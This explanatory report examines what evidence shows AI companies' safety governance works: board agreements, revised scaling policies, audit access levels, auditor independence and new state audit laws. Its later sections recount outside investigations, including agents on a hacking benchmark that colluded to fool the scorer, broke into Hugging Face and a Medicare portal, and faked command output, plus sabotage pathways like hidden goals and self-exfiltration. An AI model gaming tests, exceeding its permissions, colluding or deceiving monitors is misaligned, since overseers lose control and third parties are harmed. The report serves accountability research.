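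Under these terms, the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the Group's. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

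These agreements are better evidence of authority than a page on OpenAI's website, because the company cannot quietly rewrite the terms and a public official can act if it breaks them. They also specifically cover the power to stop a release, whereas Anthropic's Trust acts mainly by choosing directors. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board at the start, which made the right of one board to remove the other's members a weaker check.

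The agreements cannot show how the committee uses its powers. If it never halts a release, it may have found every model acceptable, or it may approve whatever managers propose. To tell which, an outsider would need its minutes, the test results it received and some record of the changes it asked the company to make. The outsider would also need to know which versions the committee examined, because the agreements give it legal power over all of OpenAI's models, including new versions, but do not show that anyone reviewed a particular one.

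### A rule that the company can rewrite

Some of the most specific rules about AI development are in policies that companies write for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models, and pledged to pause if it could not put them in place in time. A user who asked the AI what would stop Anthropic from going too far could check whether it had quoted that pledge correctly by reading the policy on the company's website.

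Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's later stock-market filing to mean that the company will not slow the pace of AI development on its own, which is consistent with this change.

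The pledge to pause was weaker evidence of control than it looked, because Anthropic could remove it before having to honour it. Under earlier versions of the policy, the board approved changes in consultation with the Trust, which did not give the trustees a veto. A company may still have good reasons to revise a policy. It would be odd to bind a fast-moving field permanently to a document from 2023, and a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals.

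It is easy to verify that the policy exists and what it says on a given day. Its authority comes from Anthropic's own management and board, so it binds the company only while they choose to keep it. Compliance is harder to check, because Anthropic writes most of the reports that would show it. A new version of the policy can also change which safeguards apply to which models.

Readers can detect changes to a company's published rules by saving dated copies and comparing versions. This also helps them spot an AI that still describes the pause pledge as current. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, makes comparison easier by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to publish significant changes, with reasons, within 30 days. It also bars them from making materially false statements about whether they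 comply. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The law makes it risky for a company to misrepresent its rules, but leaves it free to weaken many of them if it explains why.

### Use and coverage

Public records are strong evidence that a governing body exists, because they identify legal entities, directors and shares, and false entries can carry penalties. They are fair evidence of the body's formal authority if the reader checks the exceptions and looks for private agreements. They provide weak evidence that the body uses that authority, and almost no evidence of how much of the AI system its oversight covers.

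Anthropic's stock-market listing should improve the evidence on use a little. A listed company must normally report a director's appointment or departure within four business days, so an investigator could now use the SEC's website to discover a vacancy like the one Kreps left. Each year the company must also state how many times its board met and name any director who attended fewer than 75% of the meetings they were expected to attend. These disclosures would not reveal whether a director who attended every meeting had read the papers. The rules apply to directors but not to the trustees who choose them.

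Securities filings are written for investors, so they contain little information about which models a company's governance covers. They may describe a safety committee and the risks of the company's products, but they do not normally list each model in use, the tests it passed and who approved it. OpenAI or Anthropic could also replace the model in its chat product without amending its certificate of incorporation.

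## What does an outside auditor need to see?

An outside auditor can ask for private records, such as minutes, test results and release checklists, that would show whether a safety committee used its powers and which model it was considering. The quality of her report is limited by the access she gets, and a company that chooses and pays her may influence what she is willing to write.

### Grades of access

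*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes five grades of access, adapted from a scale by Stephen Casper and colleagues. With behavioural access, an auditor can only question the model. Outside-the-box access adds documents, such as system cards and summaries of the training data. Grey-box access lets the auditor see some of the model's internal activity, usually in a secure environment or under a confidentiality agreement. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the training process. State-embedded access, which mainly describes China, means officials inspect the system under their own legal powers.

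This scale ranks an auditor's access to the model, not to the company. An auditor checking the claim "the safety committee approved this release" would learn more from the committee's minutes and an hour with its members than from complete white-box access, because a model's weights do not record how a committee voted. Brundage and colleagues therefore list access to the organisation separately from access to its systems. Organisational access ranges from receiving an organisation chart and written statements from the company to interviewing anyone relevant and reading internal messages about safety.

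Checking coverage still requires some technical access. One method is to build a statistical signature of the approved model and look for it in the deployed product.

Companies have good reason to worry about giving auditors access, because a stolen copy of the weights would be valuable to a competitor and dangerous if misused. Brundage and colleagues suggest measures from other industries, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops. Auditors also need to keep their tests hidden from the company, which could otherwise train the model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

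### The four assurance levels

The AI Assurance Levels combine access with time and method. Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Questions to several versions of the model; written statements; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
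| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; breaches of policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, staff and decisions, including internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion between several parties |
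| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 she uses the company's documents as a guide but bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her and that the areas she sampled are typical of the rest, so an AAL-2 audit is much better at finding mistakes than fraud.

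At AAL-3, auditors no longer need most of that trust, but they still have to assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who expected the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that person. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to verifying an arms control treaty and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with AI safety standards.

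In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-4 "infeasible today" and AAL-3 at least very difficult. They thought AAL-2 might be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

### Following one approval through the levels

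Suppose a company says its safety committee approved the release of a new model. At AAL-1, the auditor would see an organisation chart showing the committee, receive a written statement that the committee had approved the release, and interview a few senior people about who reports to whom. She might also see a short record of the decision. If nothing contradicted the company's account, she could say so, but she would have little chance of noticing if someone had written the record after the launch.

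At AAL-2 she could read the release checklist, the committee's decision record and the log of concerns that staff had raised, and compare them with what engineers and policy staff separately told her about the release. She could also repeat some of the tests that the committee had relied on. If the deployed version matched the approved one, she could reach a conclusion like that of the auditors in Brundage and colleagues' example, who "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". A release gate is a checkpoint that a model must pass before launch.

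The words "this deployment" are an important limit. Suppose the company made 40 releases and significant changes in a year, and two of them bypassed the committee. An auditor who examined ten at random would have a 56% chance of missing both. If she examined 20, the chance would still be about 24%.

The auditor should also find out who wrote the minutes, because any records the company's AI drafted are in-channel evidence. She can get evidence outside that channel by interviewing the committee's members before they reread the AI's notes. If three members recall a long argument about a failed test that is missing from the minutes, she has learned something she could not have found in the documents.

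At AAL-3 the auditor would follow the decision as it happened. Internal messages might show that managers had promised customers a launch date before the committee met, or that the committee had delayed the release until engineers fixed a fault. Either would be much better evidence of whether the committee really uses its authority than a record of the vote. She could also look at every other release, including releases of models that only employees use. But if an AI had tampered with the monitoring tools she relied on, she might get a false picture of all this.

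Under AAL-4, the audit would be done by several teams that were not chosen by the company and shared no tools or data. They could interview staff at short notice, offer rewards to whistleblowers and use hardware checks to look for unapproved copies of the model. They could establish that the committee had actually made a decision about the system now running, but not that the decision was wise.

An audit's findings can become outdated when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review major releases as they occur, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on and lapse if they changed.

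### The audit gap

An auditor may be able to confirm that a committee approved a model but not that the committee's beliefs about it were true. Suppose the members voted yes because they had read in a report that the model had no hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu argue that today's tests cannot establish this, because a model that hides an aim during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They contend that laws and guidelines nonetheless increasingly call for this kind of assurance, and they use the term "audit gap" for the mismatch between the access this requires and the access outsiders have.

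To look for the gap, they compiled a table of 21 entries. Seventeen are laws, guidelines and other governance documents from 13 jurisdictions. The other four, included for comparison, are the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, a United Nations resolution, the AI companies' own safety frameworks and a vetoed California bill. For each entry, they estimated the grade of access its evidence depends on and compared it with what evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute could routinely get in 2024 and 2025.

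A green rating meant that access was enough, amber meant a secure-access arrangement could in principle close the gap, and red meant the entry called for access that evaluators do not have at scale. No entry was entirely green. Sixteen were amber, three were red, and the United Nations resolution has no rating. Singapore's entry got the best rating, part green and part amber, because its testing toolkit is mostly limited to properties that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness.

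The ratings involve much judgement. California's SB 53 and the European Union's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models have the same access code in the table, but the first is rated red and the second amber. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original texts, and they count four red entries in their discussion while the table shows three. They say the ratings partly reflect what they think evaluators ought to be able to supply. When they recoded five disputed amber entries, the overall result held. It would probably survive most recodings, because an entry counts as having a gap if it contains even one claim that outsiders cannot check.

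Their remedy is to have laws say plainly what behavioural tests can establish, and to add evidence from inside the model to the voluntary testing that already takes place. In the pilot they propose, a developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and support it in three ways:

- A linear probe would read the model's internal activity and predict when the refusal should occur.
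- Activation patching, which swaps part of that activity for activity from a different input, would test whether the parts identified actually cause the refusal.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training would show whether the mechanism came from that training.

An outside verifier would repeat all three inside a secure computing environment and publish the results, including any failures. Someone other than the developer would set the pass marks in advance. The probe would need a score of at least 0.95, meaning that it would correctly rank a random pair of examples, one of each kind, at least 95% of the time.

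Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this could work now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet on the largest ones. The objection they take most seriously is that a probe can give repeatable results without capturing the real cause of the behaviour, which would replace one kind of weak assurance with another. Requiring three kinds of evidence to agree reduces that risk but does not remove it. The detectors that Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tried worked on some models and tasks but not others, which gives some reason for caution. Seth and Sankarapu both work at Lexsi Labs, which could benefit from the proposal if it sells interpretability tools or services. That is a reason for someone else to run the pilot, but it does not affect their argument about what tests can show.

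### Does governance depend on the company's consent?

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that better access would not solve the main problem, because auditors get access only if the company cooperates. He holds that governing requires a judge who is separate from the party being judged, so a football team that officiates at its own match is not refereeing at all. AI companies set their own risk thresholds, run the tests and decide whether to release their models, so he denies that their safety frameworks count as governance.

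Sawaf then asks whether any arrangement could cope with the full range of threats, from contained harms, such as a chatbot misleading a vulnerable user, through deliberate misuse, to an AI taking serious action that no human has authorised. Regulators learn about AI systems mainly from what companies report, and auditors see what companies show them. Both therefore depend on companies' cooperation, which Sawaf argues becomes less reliable as the threats become more severe. A company has more to hide when the danger is greater, it may not know that its system has changed, and in the most severe cases it may no longer control the system.

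Sawaf would put a "judgment layer" between the AI and its users. A body outside the company would run this layer, which would check every request and response against rules set by governments before letting it through. He leaves the technical design to a later paper.

A company's cooperation with an auditor need not be voluntary. Sawaf cites financial audits, drug approval and bank supervision as examples of proper separation, but in all three the company holds most of the evidence and hands it over because the consequences of refusing would be too severe. AI auditors could have similar leverage. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already may. If a company kept its committee's records secret, the auditor would report that nobody could confirm the approval.

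Sawaf anticipates part of this reply, arguing that a stricter law would still reach the AI through the company, so the regulator would see no more than before. But his own layer has the same weakness. The company would have to send all its traffic through the layer, and someone would have to check that the company was not also running a copy of the AI without the layer.

His argument about shared failures also applies better to a model that judges its own outputs than to a committee of people. If the model's behaviour drifts, its judgement may drift too, whereas the committee does not drift with the model. The committee does have a conflict of interest, because it has the same employer as the engineers, but an auditor can examine that by the usual methods.

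The reply fails if an AI has altered the committee's test results without anyone noticing, because penalties influence only people who know the facts. An audit that catches careless companies is still worth having even if it would miss a deceptive AI, although Sawaf's pass-or-fail test implies that such weaker audits are useless.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

An auditor with excellent access may still soften her report if she fears losing the client. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating. Investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed. Today leading AI companies mostly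 choose their own evaluators and often pay them.

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee must never depend on her findings, but that this rule is not enough, because she may still hope for more work. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, require a cooling-off period for people who move between the company and the audit firm, and limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client. Other fields often set that limit at 10% or 15%. That would be hard to meet in an industry with so few leading companies, since a firm with five equal clients would get 20% of its income from each.

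Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay for their audits but not choose their auditors. The auditors would be independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed bodies of experts that check an AI system against stated criteria. Companies would pay into a compulsory fund, and the fund's administrator would choose the IVO for each job and pay it as it completed agreed stages. A company could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. A separate oversight body would license the IVOs and check samples of their work.

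Parts of this design already exist elsewhere. Listed companies in the United States pay compulsory fees to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid for the government's review of their products since 1992. Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta to add more money.

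Before starting work, the IVO would write down its question, the version of the system it would examine and the evidence it needed. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If the evidence never arrived, the IVO could report a finding of "insufficient evidence", so a company could not pass by withholding records. An organization may also be unable to supply the records. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside supplier for data from its automated system and could not give the state's auditors complete and timely records, which delayed later audits.

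An audit also needs rules for publishing its findings. The terms of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol let OpenAI block conclusions based on confidential information. Under the proposal from Kalkar and colleagues, a company could correct errors and dispute findings but could not suppress them. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, and regulators or courts would see it if they needed to act. The public would get a short statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limits. In the case of the committee's approval, the public might learn that the IVO had confirmed the vote on a named version but had not examined models used only by employees.

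This system would need a licensing body, a fund administrator, an arbitrator and organisations to certify individual evaluators, most of which do not exist. It would also move some of the risk to whoever appoints the fund's administrator, since a government could favour lenient auditors as easily as a company could. It would not quickly widen the small pool of experts, many of whom have worked with the companies' staff and share their views about which risks matter. The people designing this market may also work in it. Kalkar and Chowdhury belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and staff of METR and Apollo Research helped write the AAL proposal.

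Governments could do some of the auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, including aviation and finance. It found that public bodies tend to be more involved when the possible harm is severe, the information is sensitive and claims are expensive to check. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in tests that need grey-box or white-box access, while private firms under public supervision handle most governance and security audits. Under that division, a private auditor could check the committee's approval and a government team could examine the model. The study did not measure whether the audits worked.

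### What the law requires

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, goes further in this respect than the laws of California and New York, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) reports that most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that the annual audits begin a year later. The audits apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

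These companies should be able to afford a thorough audit. An AAL-2 audit would cost an estimated $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. But the maximum penalty for a first violation is no higher than that estimate, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to pay for an audit.

The law could cover the committee's approval. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the bill as requiring each large developer to publish a safety framework that includes, among other things, its internal governance, and as setting rules for auditors' access and for publishing audit results. An auditor could therefore check whether the company had followed its own approval process. But the company writes that process, so a company with an undemanding process could pass easily.

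The developer also hires the auditor, who must be competent and financially independent of it, according to Kalkar and colleagues. They put the average gap between leading laboratories' model releases at about two months, so a yearly audit would typically look back at about six releases. The state will receive some information sooner, because developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

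California has focused on the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues report that SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations apply to a state agency for recognition as IVOs, with recognition required by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Neither law requires developers to commission an IVO evaluation or audit. An auditor's presence on the state's register therefore doesn't show that it has examined any particular company. Connecticut has set up a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs, and companies that pass can use the result to support their case in civil lawsuits.

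When Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2026, one bill on outside audits was before Congress and another was in draft. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce. The discussion draft, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also proposes audits twice a year. It would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct and override some state AI laws, which could affect the Illinois requirement before the first audit takes place. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September also calls for outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

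Few other governments have gone as far as Illinois. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that regulate AI but have no frontier developer of their own. Of these, only the European Union legally required companies to evaluate the models they build. Like the UK AI Security Institute, almost all the evaluation bodies identified in the study lacked the power to act on their findings.

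The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the developer has not provided enough information. That power concerns the model, so an expert who wanted to know whether a safety committee had approved it would also need the company's records.

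## What have outside investigators been able to establish so far?

The first audits under the Illinois law will not begin until 2028, so outsiders have learned about the inner workings of AI companies mainly from investigations the companies agreed to. METR carried out two of these in 2026. It reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage, and examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

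### METR reviews Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's autonomous actions will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its report on Opus 4.6 covers eight ways this could happen. For example, the model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide weaknesses in code, or copy itself out of the company's control.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists what Anthropic supplied. METR received the full report on February 11, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and a draft of an internal review by Anthropic staff. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR added its own evidence, such as measurements of the model's time horizon. The non-public material Anthropic supplied consisted only of documents and answers, so the review was close to AAL-1 on Brundage and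 colleagues' scale.

Readers of the published report cannot tell whether the missing passages contain the worst news. METR read all five passages during its review and judged that publishing them would not significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside.

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR said it was more confident in this because, by the time it finished, the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are useful evidence that the model does not misbehave often, but they provide little evidence about whether it would misbehave if a rare opportunity arose inside Anthropic.

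One of METR's two main objections to the evidence was that Anthropic's tests for hidden goals relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which Opus 4.6 might have recognised as tests. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had used different software and detection methods for the two models.

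The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could *not* do. Anthropic had relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. METR thought the company's follow-up might have pressured the five who changed their answers, but it didn't have a detailed enough account of the conversations to say how much.

Anthropic's private answers resolved some of METR's doubts and raised others. One experiment measured how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological faults and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments had faults nobody had noticed.

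The review also includes METR's recommendation that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. A user who knew only that Anthropic monitored the tool could have badly overestimated the extent of the monitoring.

Anthropic could redact METR's review or veto its publication. METR ended up rewording one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed the model's training. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, which made a veto harder to hide because people could have asked why the review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

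Anthropic improved the report after seeing METR's comments, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. But METR had mostly checked whether Anthropic's reasoning followed from its evidence, and had much less opportunity to check whether Anthropic had described that evidence correctly.

### Hugging Face discovers an intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI tries to break into target programs. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents looking for ways to cheat found they could leave messages for one another, and many went on to attack Hugging Face.

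Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20. The first public evidence came from the victim, which had its own records and reasons to publish them, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident secret by staying silent.

Hugging Face's records also had limits as evidence. The agents had been inside some of its systems, so an investigator would need to know which logs they could have altered. The company could see that someone had broken in, but establishing whose agents they were required OpenAI's records.

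Investigators could compare the two companies' records on at least one point. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders' access on July 13, and METR later found that the agents' transcripts matched that account. Somebody would have had to falsify records at both companies to fake the match.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices in late July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. METR took no payment, but its analysis used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

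METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

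OpenAI supplied the records behind these findings. For the first two visits, it provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that the collection was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. In all, METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, who helped it understand how the company had put the collections together.

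METR tested whether transcripts were missing by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had left out a large group of agents, METR would have found many messages with no matching transcript. The test could not reveal agents missing from both the transcripts and the message board, and METR knew that some agents had also exchanged files elsewhere.

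It was harder to establish that the records were accurate. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained output that agents had faked to make it look as though they had run a different command. The cases METR found were small, obvious trials, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to notice. Agents also had administrator access to the system that held the message board by July 19, according to OpenAI, which did not copy the board until July 20. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the board significantly, but could not rule it out.

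The transcripts and messages are therefore in-channel evidence, even though people collected them from OpenAI's computers. METR still had reasons to trust most of what it read. If agents had been attempting serious forgeries, METR would have expected to find some that were better than the crude trials but still detectable, and it found none. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool a scoring program.

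METR also depended on AI to read the records. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, or word fragments, and a person would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens of ordinary English. METR gave most of this work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One copy overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR said it could not rule out that some copies had lied.

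Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls METR's work "not exactly a complete study". The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but METR made much the same criticism of its own work. METR also said that it could not have investigated so much material in the time without AI. With longer access, it could have checked its results by having people read random passages and by repeating the analysis with another developer's model.

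### Questions OpenAI excluded

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, on matters such as which models took part, what they did and whether they hid it. OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into the affected systems, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

The investigation thus revealed a great deal about the agents but little about their governance. It established that hundreds of agents took part in an attack over several days, but not who at OpenAI should have noticed, what authority that person had to stop the test, or whether anyone tried. METR also could not follow some promising leads. For example, one OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why they obeyed one another's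 requests, but investigating this was out of scope.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Such a statement is a useful safeguard because readers can at least learn from METR when something important is missing.

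METR did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents. It said this concern had affected its judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. Refusing payment does not remove this pressure, because an investigator who depends on invitations still has a reason to avoid upsetting developers.

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong responded to the *Brief independent investigation* by calling for investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The commenter wanted the law to require this after sufficiently serious incidents if companies would not grant it voluntarily. Such a law would let investigators ask about safeguards and management even if the company did not want to answer.

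According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI and METR published separate findings on August 26. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims, so METR's independent report is not an endorsement of OpenAI's.

### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government learned of this from OpenAI in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face incident.

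For about three months, the Australian government said nothing about the intrusion because it did not know about it. It depended on OpenAI to learn that there was anything to look for. Once OpenAI had told it, the government could search its own logs for traces, provided it had kept them. An investigator who found no complaint from the government in August would have been wrong to conclude that no agent had entered its systems.

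OpenAI deserves some credit for telling the government. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that by early October the company had been reviewing its agents' activity for months and notifying the organisations affected. Outsiders still need to know how many incidents that review missed. They could estimate this by asking possible victims to search their own records without seeing OpenAI's list. If victims found ten intrusions and OpenAI had already listed eight of them, its review would seem to be finding about 80% of the intrusions that victims can detect. Both OpenAI and the victims could still miss the most carefully hidden ones.

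A lawsuit may uncover more. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". So far this is only the state's allegation. If the case proceeds, the state can seek internal records and question staff under oath, including about the safeguards and decisions that METR had agreed not to examine.

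### From "employee-like access" to four pilots

The summer's incidents increased pressure for a more permanent arrangement. In September Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with ongoing access to its systems and staff. Sam Altman said on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same, and promised "employee-like access".

Researchers quickly proposed what this should mean. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. It also recommended that evaluators examine how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether the models are aligned. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*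 (2026) warned that the assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

OpenAI published its own principles on September 22. They included time for the company to fix problems before an assessor made those problems public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use. It is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because the company cannot undo that before publication.

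On September 29, OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it.

On November 16 OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, and two other AI research organisations, Goodfire and Transluce. Their terms differ considerably, according to ITPro, Mother Jones and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

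| Assessor | Task | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak to and may withhold information |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find and correct faults | "Deep access", with no detailed definition; the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will publish findings |
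| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

These terms improve on the six days METR spent at OpenAI in the summer. Depending on the task, assessors can use unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will also see records of flagged behaviour and interventions, which could provide direct evidence of whether OpenAI's safeguards operate when a model misbehaves.

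Outside assessors still have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list.

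*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. It adds that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. The accord is easier to meet, because a company can commission an independent assessment without giving anyone an employee's access.

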